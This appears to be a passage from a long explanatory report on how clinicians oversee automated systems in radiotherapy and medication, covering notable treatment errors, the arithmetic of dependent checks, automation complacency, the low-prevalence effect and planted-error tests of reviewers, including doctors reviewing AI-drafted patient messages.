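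| February 2006 | A radiographer asked why the plan was marked "Rejected", and a senior planner looked at it again | Error found, which exposed the overdose |

The senior planner who caught the mismatch in January had never planned this treatment and did not know the procedure had changed. Epstein suggests that this helped, because the planner had no habit to follow. The correction did not lead anyone to the error in Norris's plan, although her treatment ran for most of that month. When a check catches an error that a recent change could have caused, staff should look for the same error in every other case handled since the change.

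Epstein argues that the centre should have run trial plans before relying on the new system, and estimates the chance of a similar failure at more than one in four per plan. That estimate overstates the rate of overdoses because it counts the two lucky plans as failures. The case for testing is still strong, since three of the first five plans ran into the problem.

People have long made the mistake of doing by hand what software already does. Public Health England's *Radiotherapy error and near miss reporting* describes another British case, in which staff applied a correction factor that a new planning system had already applied. Between 1982 and 1991, 1,045 patients received 5% to 30% less radiation than they should have.

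A process map can help prevent this if it records what each remaining manual step receives, in what units, and what has already been done to that input. The team should recheck those entries after every software change, even for treatments it supposedly doesn't affect. ICRP advises clinics to avoid running two methods side by side. If a rare treatment has to stay on the old method, the same one or two people should always do it.

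### The arithmetic of layered checks

The psychologist James Reason compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In a passage that Longreads quotes, Wachter argues that shrinking the holes or adding overlapping slices usually works better than trying to eliminate human error. An added slice helps less if its holes line up with those in the other slices.

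Imagine three checks, each of which misses 10% of errors. If they are independent, meaning that whether one check misses an error has no bearing on whether the next one does, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 error in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of errors look valid to every check, as the Septra order did. Call this share c. The checks are independent for the remaining errors, and each misses a share m of them. An error gets past all three checks if it is one of those that look valid to everyone, or if it is an ordinary error that all three happen to miss:

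share getting through = c + (1 − c)m³

To compare this fairly with the first case, each check on its own should still miss 10% of all errors. A single check misses all of the errors that look valid and a share m of the rest, so

0.10 = c + (1 − c)m

m = (0.10 − c) / (1 − c) = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Each check therefore catches ordinary errors better than before, missing about 5.3% of them. The total that gets through is

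0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

About 5% of errors now reach the patient, roughly 50 times as many as would if the checks were independent. Nearly all of these errors looked valid to everyone.

The same formula, with the power changed to match the number of checks, shows how little extra layers can add:

| Errors that look valid to every check | Past 1 check | Past 2 checks | Past 3 checks | Past 4 checks |
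|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

If c, the share of errors that look valid to everyone, is 5%, a third check catches few additional errors and a fourth catches almost none. Making the existing checks more careful also barely helps, because the share of errors that gets through can never fall below c. A check that looks at different evidence can lower c, and if c falls from 5% to 1%, the share that gets past three checks falls from about 5% to about 1%.

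The first column is the same in every row, so a hospital that measures each check separately will find that each misses 10% of errors, whether the three together let through 1 or 50 of every 1,000 errors. To find out which, it has to follow the same errors through all three checks.

The 5% is only an example, and nobody knows the true figure for most clinical processes. The model also divides errors too neatly, because two checks may miss a real error that a third would flag. The formula is therefore a poor way to predict a hospital's accident rate, but it shows why multiplying miss rates together can make a process look far safer than it is.

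### What makes checks depend on each other

Checks often rely on the same data. *Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a 17-month-old with an infection around the eye, whose doctors based an antibiotic dose on the weight a nurse had recorded on arrival. If a recorded weight is wrong, the doctor, the ordering software and the pharmacist can all calculate correctly and agree on the wrong dose. In radiotherapy, checks can likewise rely on the same prescription and planning margins, as Court and colleagues' plans with the wrong margins showed.

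People also trust the step before theirs. ICRP says a major error is extremely unlikely when two people calculate a dose and agree to within 5%, because both would have to make the same mistake in the same direction. It adds that the calculations must not influence each other, and an accident at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre in September 2015 shows why.

The patient needed 20 Gy in five sessions, divided equally between two beams from opposite sides. The Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* reports that one radiographer forgot to divide the dose between the beams, and a second reached the same wrong answer. A checking program called RadCalc then showed that their result was about 100% too high, but the radiographers did not act on the warning because they did not understand the program well and lacked confidence in using it for this kind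 of treatment. A physicist later obtained figures from RadCalc that seemed to agree with the manual calculation. The program's saved screen shows that they agreed because the dose entered for one beam had changed from the correct 200 centigrays to 400. The patient received twice the intended dose.

RadCalc used a different method and gave the right answer at first, but it stopped being an independent check when its input was changed to match the result it was supposed to test. A disagreement is the most useful result two checks can produce, and a clinic can miss its value if staff treat it as a problem with the second check.

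Other checks are dependent by design, because they only confirm that two records match:

| Check | What it compares | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode scan at the bedside | The packet and the patient's wristband with the order | The order |
| Record-and-verify system on a treatment machine | The machine's settings with the stored plan | The stored plan |
| Second person repeating a calculation from the same form | One result with another | The number they both started from |
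| Radiation detector on the patient's skin | The dose delivered with the dose planned | The prescription |

Reading down the middle column is a quick way to find weaknesses that the checks share. If several checks compare their result with the same record, and nobody checks that record against its source, an error in it will pass them all. The detector measures radiation directly, so the form could not affect its reading, and it could have revealed the Glasgow error at the first session. IPEM's *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, a British professional guide, notes that measuring the delivered dose can catch some significant errors. However, ICRP warns that these measurements are difficult or unsuitable for some newer techniques, including those that vary the intensity across each beam.

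New technology can also leave a clinic with fewer checks. In 2004 a French hospital began shaping its beams by moving part of the machine during treatment instead of placing a metal wedge in the beam. It stopped calculating the monitor units independently because its software could not handle the new method, and stopped using detectors on patients because the readings had become harder to interpret. Some staff then misread the English labels in the planning software and chose the setting for metal wedges, an error that the two dropped checks were the most likely to show. At least 23 patients received 20% to 35% too much radiation, and ICRP attributes four deaths to the accident.

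### Automated dispensing cabinets

An automated dispensing cabinet is a computer-controlled drug cupboard on the ward. A nurse chooses the patient and the drug on its screen, and the cabinet opens the correct drawer and records what the nurse takes. The cabinet usually gets each patient's drug list from the pharmacy's computer, so a pharmacy error can appear on the ward as an instruction.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes such a case. A doctor ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. Someone in the pharmacy accepted diltiazem, a drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the heart, as the correct entry. Staff on the ward had copied the order correctly by hand onto the patient's medication record, and a nurse had checked the copy against the original and signed it.

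The doctor's order therefore reached the bedside by two separate routes, and only one was wrong. The nurse at the cabinet noticed that the handwritten record and the screen didn't match, and believed the screen. The patient received 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, and staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and heart rate had dropped.

This failure differs from the Septra case, where the scanner and the order agreed. Here the independent check worked and the nurse saw the discrepancy, but trusted the machine more. PSQH cites a review in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice from technology 6% to 11% of the time. A rule against giving a drug until someone has traced any mismatch back to the original order would have helped more than another display of the pharmacy's entry.

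Cabinets also do little to stop an error made after the order is written. In PSNet's *Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places*, an emergency department nurse misread a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin (Dilantin) as 8,000 mg. The right dose needed four vials, but the nurse collected 32 from three dispensing cabinets and used two intravenous bags and an extra line to give it all. The patient died within minutes. Several doctors and a pharmacist were within 100 feet, but the nurse did not ask anyone to check the calculation. Emptying several cabinets for one dose should have been a warning, and it might have stopped a nurse who was familiar with a normal dose.

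### What the technology prevents

None of these cases is a good argument for going back to paper. A barcode scan can stop a nurse from giving a drug to the wrong patient or, if the order is right, from picking up the wrong drug or strength. A record-and-verify system prevents some mistakes in positioning the patient. Drug cabinets control access and keep a log, from which investigators in the phenytoin case learned where the 32 vials came from. The World reports that even after studying the Septra overdose, Wachter would still choose a hospital with electronic records, barcodes and smart pumps.

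The Glasgow centre also had a good reason to send data electronically. According to the official guidance that Epstein quotes, copying treatment data by hand carries a high risk of error. Data-entry mistakes have made up a shrinking share of reported radiotherapy errors in the UK over five years, according to the *Safer radiotherapy biennial RTE analysis and learning report*. It also estimates that the most serious category of incident occurs in about 0.5 of every 1,000 prescriptions, counting only the incidents that clinics report.

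Epstein objects that fewer copying errors do not necessarily make patients safer, because someone who copies a number has a chance to think about it, while a network sends a wrong number everywhere at once. The Glasgow plans support both sides. The senior planner in January caught the mismatch while copying figures onto the form, but the form was also where Norris's planner used the wrong number of sessions.

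Automation can reduce the number of errors while increasing the share that gets past every check. Suppose a process has 1,000 errors a year, of which 1% look valid to every check, and each of three checks independently misses 10% of the rest. About 11 errors reach patients. Automation then cuts the errors to 200, but because every step now draws on the same record, 5% of them look valid to every check. About 10 still reach patients. Staff would see 80% fewer errors and could reasonably think the process had become much safer, although the number of patients receiving a wrong treatment had hardly changed.

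## Predicting how well a person will watch a reliable system

The share of errors that people miss depends partly on how many errors there are, so a fixed miss rate of 10% is a simplification. When a hospital buys more accurate software, its staff may become less effective at catching the errors that remain. The hospital therefore needs some way to predict whether its patients will be safer.

### Errors that reach patients

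The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. If an error reaches a patient only when the reviewer misses it, then

errors reaching patients = number of cases × system error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Here is the sum for 10,000 cases, with invented catch rates that fall as the system improves:

| System error rate | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients | Cases reviewed per error caught |
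|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| 2% | 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 125 |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 333 |

Cutting the system's error rate from 5% to 2% prevents 300 errors, but the reviewer catches 320 fewer, so 20 more reach patients. At a 1% error rate, fewer errors reach patients than at 5%, even though the reviewer misses most of the system's errors.

The reviewer of the 2% system would have to catch half of its errors to break even. The 1% system cannot do worse than the 5% one even if nobody checks it, because it makes only 100 errors, and 100 were already getting past review. An upgrade can increase the number of errors reaching patients only if the new system makes more errors than used to get through. A clinic applying this rule needs to know how many errors get through now. It can't get that number from ordinary records, because most of those errors went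 unnoticed.

The catch rate can also fall when the reviewer is as careful as before. Suppose the first system makes 500 errors, of which 400 are obvious and 100 are subtle. The reviewer catches 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, for a total of 400, or 80%. An upgrade then removes 300 of the obvious errors. At the same rates, the reviewer catches 95 of the remaining obvious errors and 20 of the subtle ones, which is 115 out of 200, or 57.5%. The number of errors that reach patients falls from 100 to 85, but a manager who saw only the catch rate might conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

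The formula treats all errors as equally harmful and ignores correct outputs that a reviewer mistakenly changes. It is still a good place to start because it separates the software's contribution to safety from the reviewer's.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer who starts missing more errors may have become worse at telling wrong plans from right ones, or may now want stronger evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions, separates the two.

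Imagine that every plan gives the physicist some impression of wrongness, which we can write as a number. Correct plans average 0 and wrong plans average something higher, but both vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap. The physicist objects to any plan whose number is above a threshold. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. Both can be calculated from the share of wrong plans the physicist stops (H, for hits) and the share of correct plans the physicist stops by mistake (F, for false alarms):

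d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Here are three reviewers:

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Wrong plans stopped | Correct plans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| With a higher threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| With lower sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

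The last two reviewers have the same catch rate but different problems. Clearer displays or more rest might help someone whose sensitivity has dropped. Someone whose threshold has risen can still tell wrong plans from correct ones, but needs a reason to act on weaker evidence. Both reviewers would score the same on a test made up entirely of wrong plans, so the test has to include correct ones.

A higher threshold can be a reasonable response to rare errors. If 1% of 10,000 plans are wrong, the reviewer at the start stops 84 of the 100 wrong plans but also about 1,570 correct ones. Raising the threshold lets 15 more wrong plans through and avoids about 910 needless objections. For a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes of any kind as possible, the best threshold, measured up from the average correct plan, is

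d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of plans that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm. With d′ at 2, the best threshold is 1 when half the plans are wrong and 3.3 when 1% are. At 3.3 the reviewer stops about 10 of the 100 wrong plans and 5 correct ones. That is only 95 mistakes in all, compared with nearly 1,600 before, but 90 of them are wrong plans that go ahead.

No clinic wants that, because missing an overdose is much worse than raising a needless query. If a miss counts as 99 times as bad, the best threshold drops back to 1. But a reviewer sees every needless query delay a plan and annoy a colleague, and may never hear about a miss.

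### Long watches

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how well British military personnel could keep watch. They looked at a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report the occasional double step. According to Noyes's short history of the subject, they typically detected fewer double steps, and did so more slowly, as the watch went on. This decline in detecting rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved performance, as did amphetamines in the short term.

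In experiments on keeping watch, the signals people must detect usually make up 2% to 5% of events, and they may be rarer in real work, according to Grier (2003). Grier's work supports the view that keeping watch takes effort, whereas researchers traditionally thought of it as tedious but undemanding.

Psychologists disagree about whether sensitivity or the threshold changes during a long watch. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016, using a new kind of task, that a loss of sensitivity does not consistently explain the decline. Fraulini and co-authors replied in 2017 that the task was unsuitable for measuring changes in either sensitivity or the threshold, and that Thomson's group had neglected research on people's expectations and on differences between individuals. A clinic can schedule breaks before this is settled, because breaks helped in Mackworth's experiments.

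The vigilance decrement applies less directly to checking a treatment plan than to watching a live monitor. Mackworth's double step was over in a moment, and anyone who missed it could not look again. In medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A physicist can likewise return to a plan after a break. A therapist watching a patient on camera during treatment, or a nurse watching heart rhythms, has a task much more like Mackworth's.

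AHRQ uses the term "vigilance decrement" for clinicians becoming less watchful because an AI model rarely makes mistakes. That is closer to complacency. The difference matters because a break may help someone who has been watching a screen for two hours, but it won't help a physicist who is well rested every morning and no longer measures the margins.

### Steady reliability and competing tasks

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer by hand and manage fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed either low or high through four 30-minute sessions for some participants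 and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability. Other participants, who only had to monitor, detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

This experiment mainly compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor. That comparison doesn't test whether people watch a system less closely the better it is, though the experiment is often cited as proof that they do. The results fit a simpler account, in which people who have other things to do stop checking a system once they think they know how it behaves. Clinical software is likely to seem steady to its users, because it works the same way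 every day until a new version or an unusual patient arrives.

The encouraging result for people with a single task suggests that a physicist with an hour set aside for plan review may do much better than one who fits it in between phone calls and machine faults. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, so the experiment cannot show how well people with a single task would monitor over months.

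Experience does not seem to protect people much from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts and beginners, whether they work alone or in teams, and the review found that neither training nor instructions prevent it. People make errors of omission, such as failing to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as following its wrong advice. Kisling and colleagues were right to recommend teaching users how the planning software can fail, since reviewers can't look for a failure they have never heard of. But a clinic should not assume that warning reviewers to stay alert will help them catch more errors.

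### Rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are fresh and have nothing else to do. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage images. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Other experiments have found something similar with tasks as simple as finding a letter T among Ls. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering the prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

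People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. A meta-analysis by Horowitz, which Caruso and colleagues later set out to extend, found that people searching for rare targets say "nothing there" more readily but are no worse at telling targets from other objects. False alarms usually fall along with hits, as signal detection theory predicts when the threshold rises.

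People also stop searching sooner. In one leading account of the effect, people have one threshold for deciding that an object is a target and another for giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare. In some experiments, the cause is that people get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it too soon. Clicking "approve" hundreds of times could create the same habit.

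When targets are rarer, people may miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. Suppose people searching 10,000 bags miss 10% of targets when half the bags contain one, and 40% when 1% do. They miss 500 targets in the first case and 40 in the second, because the miss rate rises by a factor of 4 while the number of targets falls by a factor of 50. A better system likewise leaves fewer errors uncaught as long as the miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. In the 10,000-case table, moving from the 5% system to the 2% one cuts errors by a factor of 2.5 but triples the miss rate, from 20% to 60%, so more errors get through.

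At very low frequencies, a rarer item may get through more often than a more common one. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An item in 1% of bags with a miss rate of 8% would get through in 8 of every 10,000 bags, while an item in 0.15% of bags with a miss rate of 73% would get through in 11.

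Those figures suggest that the frequency of each kind of error matters, as well as the total. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, says that up to 1% of mammograms may show cancer, but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. If 1% of treatment plans contain an error, and the errors are spread evenly over 20 kinds, a reviewer will see each kind about once in 2,000 plans.

Feedback can make people more likely to miss rare targets. Two of the baggage studies used very similar methods, except that people in one were told after every image whether they had been right. They missed more rare targets than people in the other study, probably because a long run of correct "absent" answers taught them to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar pattern among people looking for blast cells (immature blood cells). When blast cells were rare, both novices and experts who received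 feedback raised their thresholds for reporting one, while those who received no feedback showed no significant change.

A treatment reviewer rarely learns for certain whether a plan was right. That might weaken the effect in a clinic, although the reviewer could take every uneventful treatment as a sign that the plan was right. Without feedback, people sorting images sometimes show the opposite effect, widening a category as its members become rare. Similarly, a physicist who has not seen a serious error for months might start sending plans back for trivial errors. Feedback can also make people object too readily, as exaggerated reports of missed cancers did in an experiment based on breast screening.

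### When checking less makes sense

A person who checks a reliable system only occasionally may be making good use of limited time. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" for missing signals. Someone who divides attention as well as possible between several tasks will look at the most reliable one least often, and will sometimes miss a failure. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than an ideal monitor would have, not just that they missed something.

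Suppose a physicist has an hour for extra checks, each of which takes three minutes and always finds the error if there is one. Automatic outlines are wrong in 1% of cases and typed prescriptions in 5%. Twenty checks will find an average of one error if spent on prescriptions, or 0.2 if spent on outlines. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the physicist should spend the whole hour on prescriptions and let every wrong outline through. Checking outlines is better only if a wrong outline is more than five times as harmful as a wrong prescription.

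The physicist's choice is sensible, but the hospital may not know about it. If its safety case depends on case-by-case approval, the hospital believes that someone examines every outline, when the physicist actually signs them all after checking only some. The hospital should either provide enough time to check every outline, or openly accept that most will go unchecked and make sure the software is good enough for that.

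*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* was an attempt to provide the standard that Moray and Inagaki wanted. The researchers calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. In that simulation, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People whose automation had constant, high reliability used a less efficient strategy than others, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

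### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers expect that the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that helps surgeons keep track of where they are in a patient's body. Surgeons with a more automated version should work faster and more accurately, but do worse if it fails.

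The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted automation as greater if the machine did more within a stage of the task, or if it took on later stages, such as choosing what to do. Because few experiments reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the results and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

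| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The correlations all have the predicted sign, but individual experiments varied a lot. Awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Tau is based on ranks and measures how consistently results moved in one direction, so a tau of −0.34 doesn't mean performance fell by a third.

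The trade-off looked steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

In the table, "breakdown" also means that the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, so the result depends partly on skills that may have faded. A radiotherapy reviewer more often faces a plausible but wrong plan from software that is still running. The meta-analysis counted failing to notice wrong advice as a loss of awareness, for which the evidence was more mixed.

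Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern in more realistic work. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, with varying degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures. In their earlier reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

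Wickens and colleagues made five criticisms of the study:

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close. The procedure system kept working, so the study did not test what happens when the automation itself fails.
- The measure of awareness asked which readings were important. Operators could answer from general knowledge without knowing whether a valve was currently open or closed.
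- The crews' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- Nobody measured performance while everything was working normally, so there was nothing to compare the failures with.

The first criticism is the most damaging. The equivalent in radiotherapy would be testing whether people catch bad automatic plans by giving them a patient with unusual anatomy and software that handles it correctly. Good software ought to help with an unusual patient, so an improvement there is little evidence of what happens when the software is wrong.

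In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion that the model has little support in complex work. They have a good case on that narrower point, because 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and Wickens and colleagues agree that whether the effect holds in real workplaces is still open. The lumberjack effect is therefore a reason for a clinic to test how its staff cope when the software fails, but not to assume that more automation will always make them cope worse.

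### Which results have been tested on clinicians

The low-prevalence effect has the most direct evidence from medicine. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research showing that trained radiologists are susceptible to it, and calls it stubborn. The effect should also matter in screening, since only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease. But laboratory studies of radiologists looking at medical images have given conflicting results on how much rare disease changes the radiologists' sensitivity and how much it changes their threshold.

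These studies are about finding disease in an image, which differs from finding a mistake in a computer's work. Someone who looks in the right place can, at least in principle, see a tumour, but a margin of 3 mm looks normal even when it is wrong, and a physicist can only find the error by comparing the margin with the protocol.

The founding studies of vigilance and complacency are less closely related to clinical work. Mackworth tested military personnel, and Parasuraman and colleagues used a flight simulation. The four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that did not use students tested Air Force personnel, pilots, air traffic controllers and operators of uncrewed aircraft.

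The laboratory results give a clinic good reason to expect its catch rate to fall as errors become rarer, especially if reviewers are busy with other things. Whether patients are better off depends on the size of the drop, and the results don't show whether a rate of 80% would fall to 70% or to 40%. Experiments can measure the drop directly by having clinicians review automated output that includes deliberate errors.

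## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A planted error is a mistake deliberately added to a set of test cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Radiotherapy researchers call this hazard testing. The organisers know about every error in the set, which is never true of a hospital's ordinary records. A clinic can run this kind of test before it uses new software to plan real treatments.

### Setting up the test

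Nealon and colleagues took their errors from a failure mode and effects analysis of the RPA. An error qualified if it had happened before, had a severity score above 3, and could be reproduced. The list included a wrong prescription, a scan that cut off part of the patient, and a target outline with ten slices missing. Choosing errors this way keeps the test realistic, but it leaves out failures that haven't happened yet.

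Most of the cases should be correct, and some of the correct ones should be difficult, so that reviewers have more to think about than the errors. Court and colleagues took half of their scans from a public collection of patients with unusual anatomy.

Reviewers shouldn't know what the test is for. Nealon's team told people they were judging how easy the system was to use, and explained the errors afterwards. Court's team asked physicists for a normal plan review without a checklist, since one might have pointed to the planted errors. The precaution was worthwhile, because one physicist who had never mentioned planning margins began to query them in a later round, after learning that margins were the issue.

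Normal working conditions are the hardest part of the test to reproduce. One of Nealon's five radiation therapists described every error aloud but was distracted by something nearby and approved all the scans anyway. The other four caught every error. The fifth might have done so too in a silent room, but clinics are rarely silent, so reviewers should take the test in their usual place, with their usual interruptions and no more than their usual time.

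An error that a reviewer mentions but then approves, as that therapist did, should be scored as a miss because nobody corrected it. The organisers should also count false alarms, which they can report as specificity, the share of correct cases that the reviewer leaves alone.

Nealon's team tested two other checks. Four oncology residents comparing prescriptions with the RPA's request form caught six of eight errors. The team then rearranged the form, and five new residents caught all ten. The result is encouraging, but if the two layouts were equally good, both misses would fall in the first group by chance about 18% of the time.

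The physicists who approved outlines did much worse. The first caught one of two errors before the team found a display fault and started again. The other three had only one error to find, the missing slices, and all missed it. They had to upload a file and match the names of organs before approving anything, and they saw the approval as a way to move the work along. Several also felt uncomfortable questioning a doctor's outlines. The physicists still rated their confidence in using the system at 4 out of 5, so asking reviewers how well a check works can't replace testing it.

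### Wrong entries in prostate plans

Court's team published the most relevant test for fully automated planning in September 2026. A prototype of the RPA planned treatment for 20 patients with prostate cancer, and the team deliberately entered wrong values for five of them. Two plans had a prescription of 66 Gy to the prostate instead of 60 Gy, and four had a margin of 3 mm in every direction. One plan had both errors.

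Five physicists with three months to ten years of experience reviewed the plans in their hospital's planning system. They had the prostate protocol and were told to assume a doctor had already reviewed each plan. They did not have the request form or the user guide, because the team expected many reviewers would not read them.

As the dose to the prostate showed earlier, a plan with the wrong margin can meet its goals on the target the software used and still fall short on the correct one. The same happened with the seminal vesicles and pelvic lymph nodes:

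| Target | Minimum dose to 98% of the volume | Median with the margin entered | Median with the correct margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 Gy | 59.0 Gy | 56.2 Gy |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 Gy | 46.2 Gy | 43.6 Gy |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 Gy | 44.9 Gy | 41.8 Gy |

The missing dose is at the edge, in the tissue included to allow for movement. The cancer may still get its full dose if the patient's organs stay where they were on the scan, but part of the cancer may not if they shift by more than the smaller margin allows.

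Two of the physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged many correct margins, with specificities of 13%, 31% and 63%. The table below converts these percentages to counts out of the 16 correct margins in the set. Its last column shows how often someone would catch all four errors by flagging the same number of plans at random.

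| Physicist | Wrong margins caught | Correct margins flagged | Chance of catching all four at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 63% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 28% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 4% |
| D and E | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 | 0% |

Only physicist C's result is good evidence that a reviewer could tell wrong margins from right ones. Physicist A queried 18 of the 20 plans, and would probably have caught every error even by picking those 18 at random. The three physicists raised 43 queries about margins, of which 12 were justified. Colleagues who received queries like these every day would soon stop taking them seriously.

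The physicists used reasonable methods. Two measured the margins by hand, which is awkward because a margin surrounds a three-dimensional shape. One redrew them in the planning system, but different programs draw the same margin slightly differently, so a correct margin can look wrong. Court and colleagues suggest that two programs should agree to within 1 mm, which is exactly how much the wrong margin differed from the right one towards the rectum.

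Two attempts to make the errors easier to see also failed. For half the patients, the team indicated in each target's name whether its margin was standard, but this made no clear difference. The team then added an outline 5 mm outside the original target for comparison, but specificity did not improve. For the prostate, that outline matched neither the correct margin of 4 mm and 6 mm nor the wrong one of 3 mm. The participants proposed other remedies, such as default margins and alerts, which the team has not yet tested.

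The physicists did better on prescriptions and never queried a correct one. The paper reports a detection rate of 80%, but its table and text disagree on the number of wrong prescriptions. The table lists one in each half of the set. Four of the five physicists caught the first and three caught the second, which makes 7 out of 10, or 70%. The text describes two in the second half, which makes 15 chances to catch an error. A rate of 80% would then mean 12 catches. That fits if three physicists caught both later errors and the other two caught one each, but the paper does not report this. Either rate is respectable for this kind of review.

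All five physicists worked at the same hospital, and the test did not include the checks that oncologists and therapists make. The test is still enough to show that physics review cannot be relied on to catch wrong margins in a workflow like this one.

### Drafted messages, notes and reports

Some doctors now answer patients' messages by editing a draft written by AI. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 such drafts, four of them wrong. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another contained outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

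In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, but only seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft without any edits. So for each error, at least four doctors edited the message and left the mistake in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted those reviews as careful.

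Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro's team suggested that the many correct drafts had made the doctors less watchful. That is plausible, but every doctor saw four errors in 18 drafts, so the experiment can't show what would have happened with more or fewer errors.

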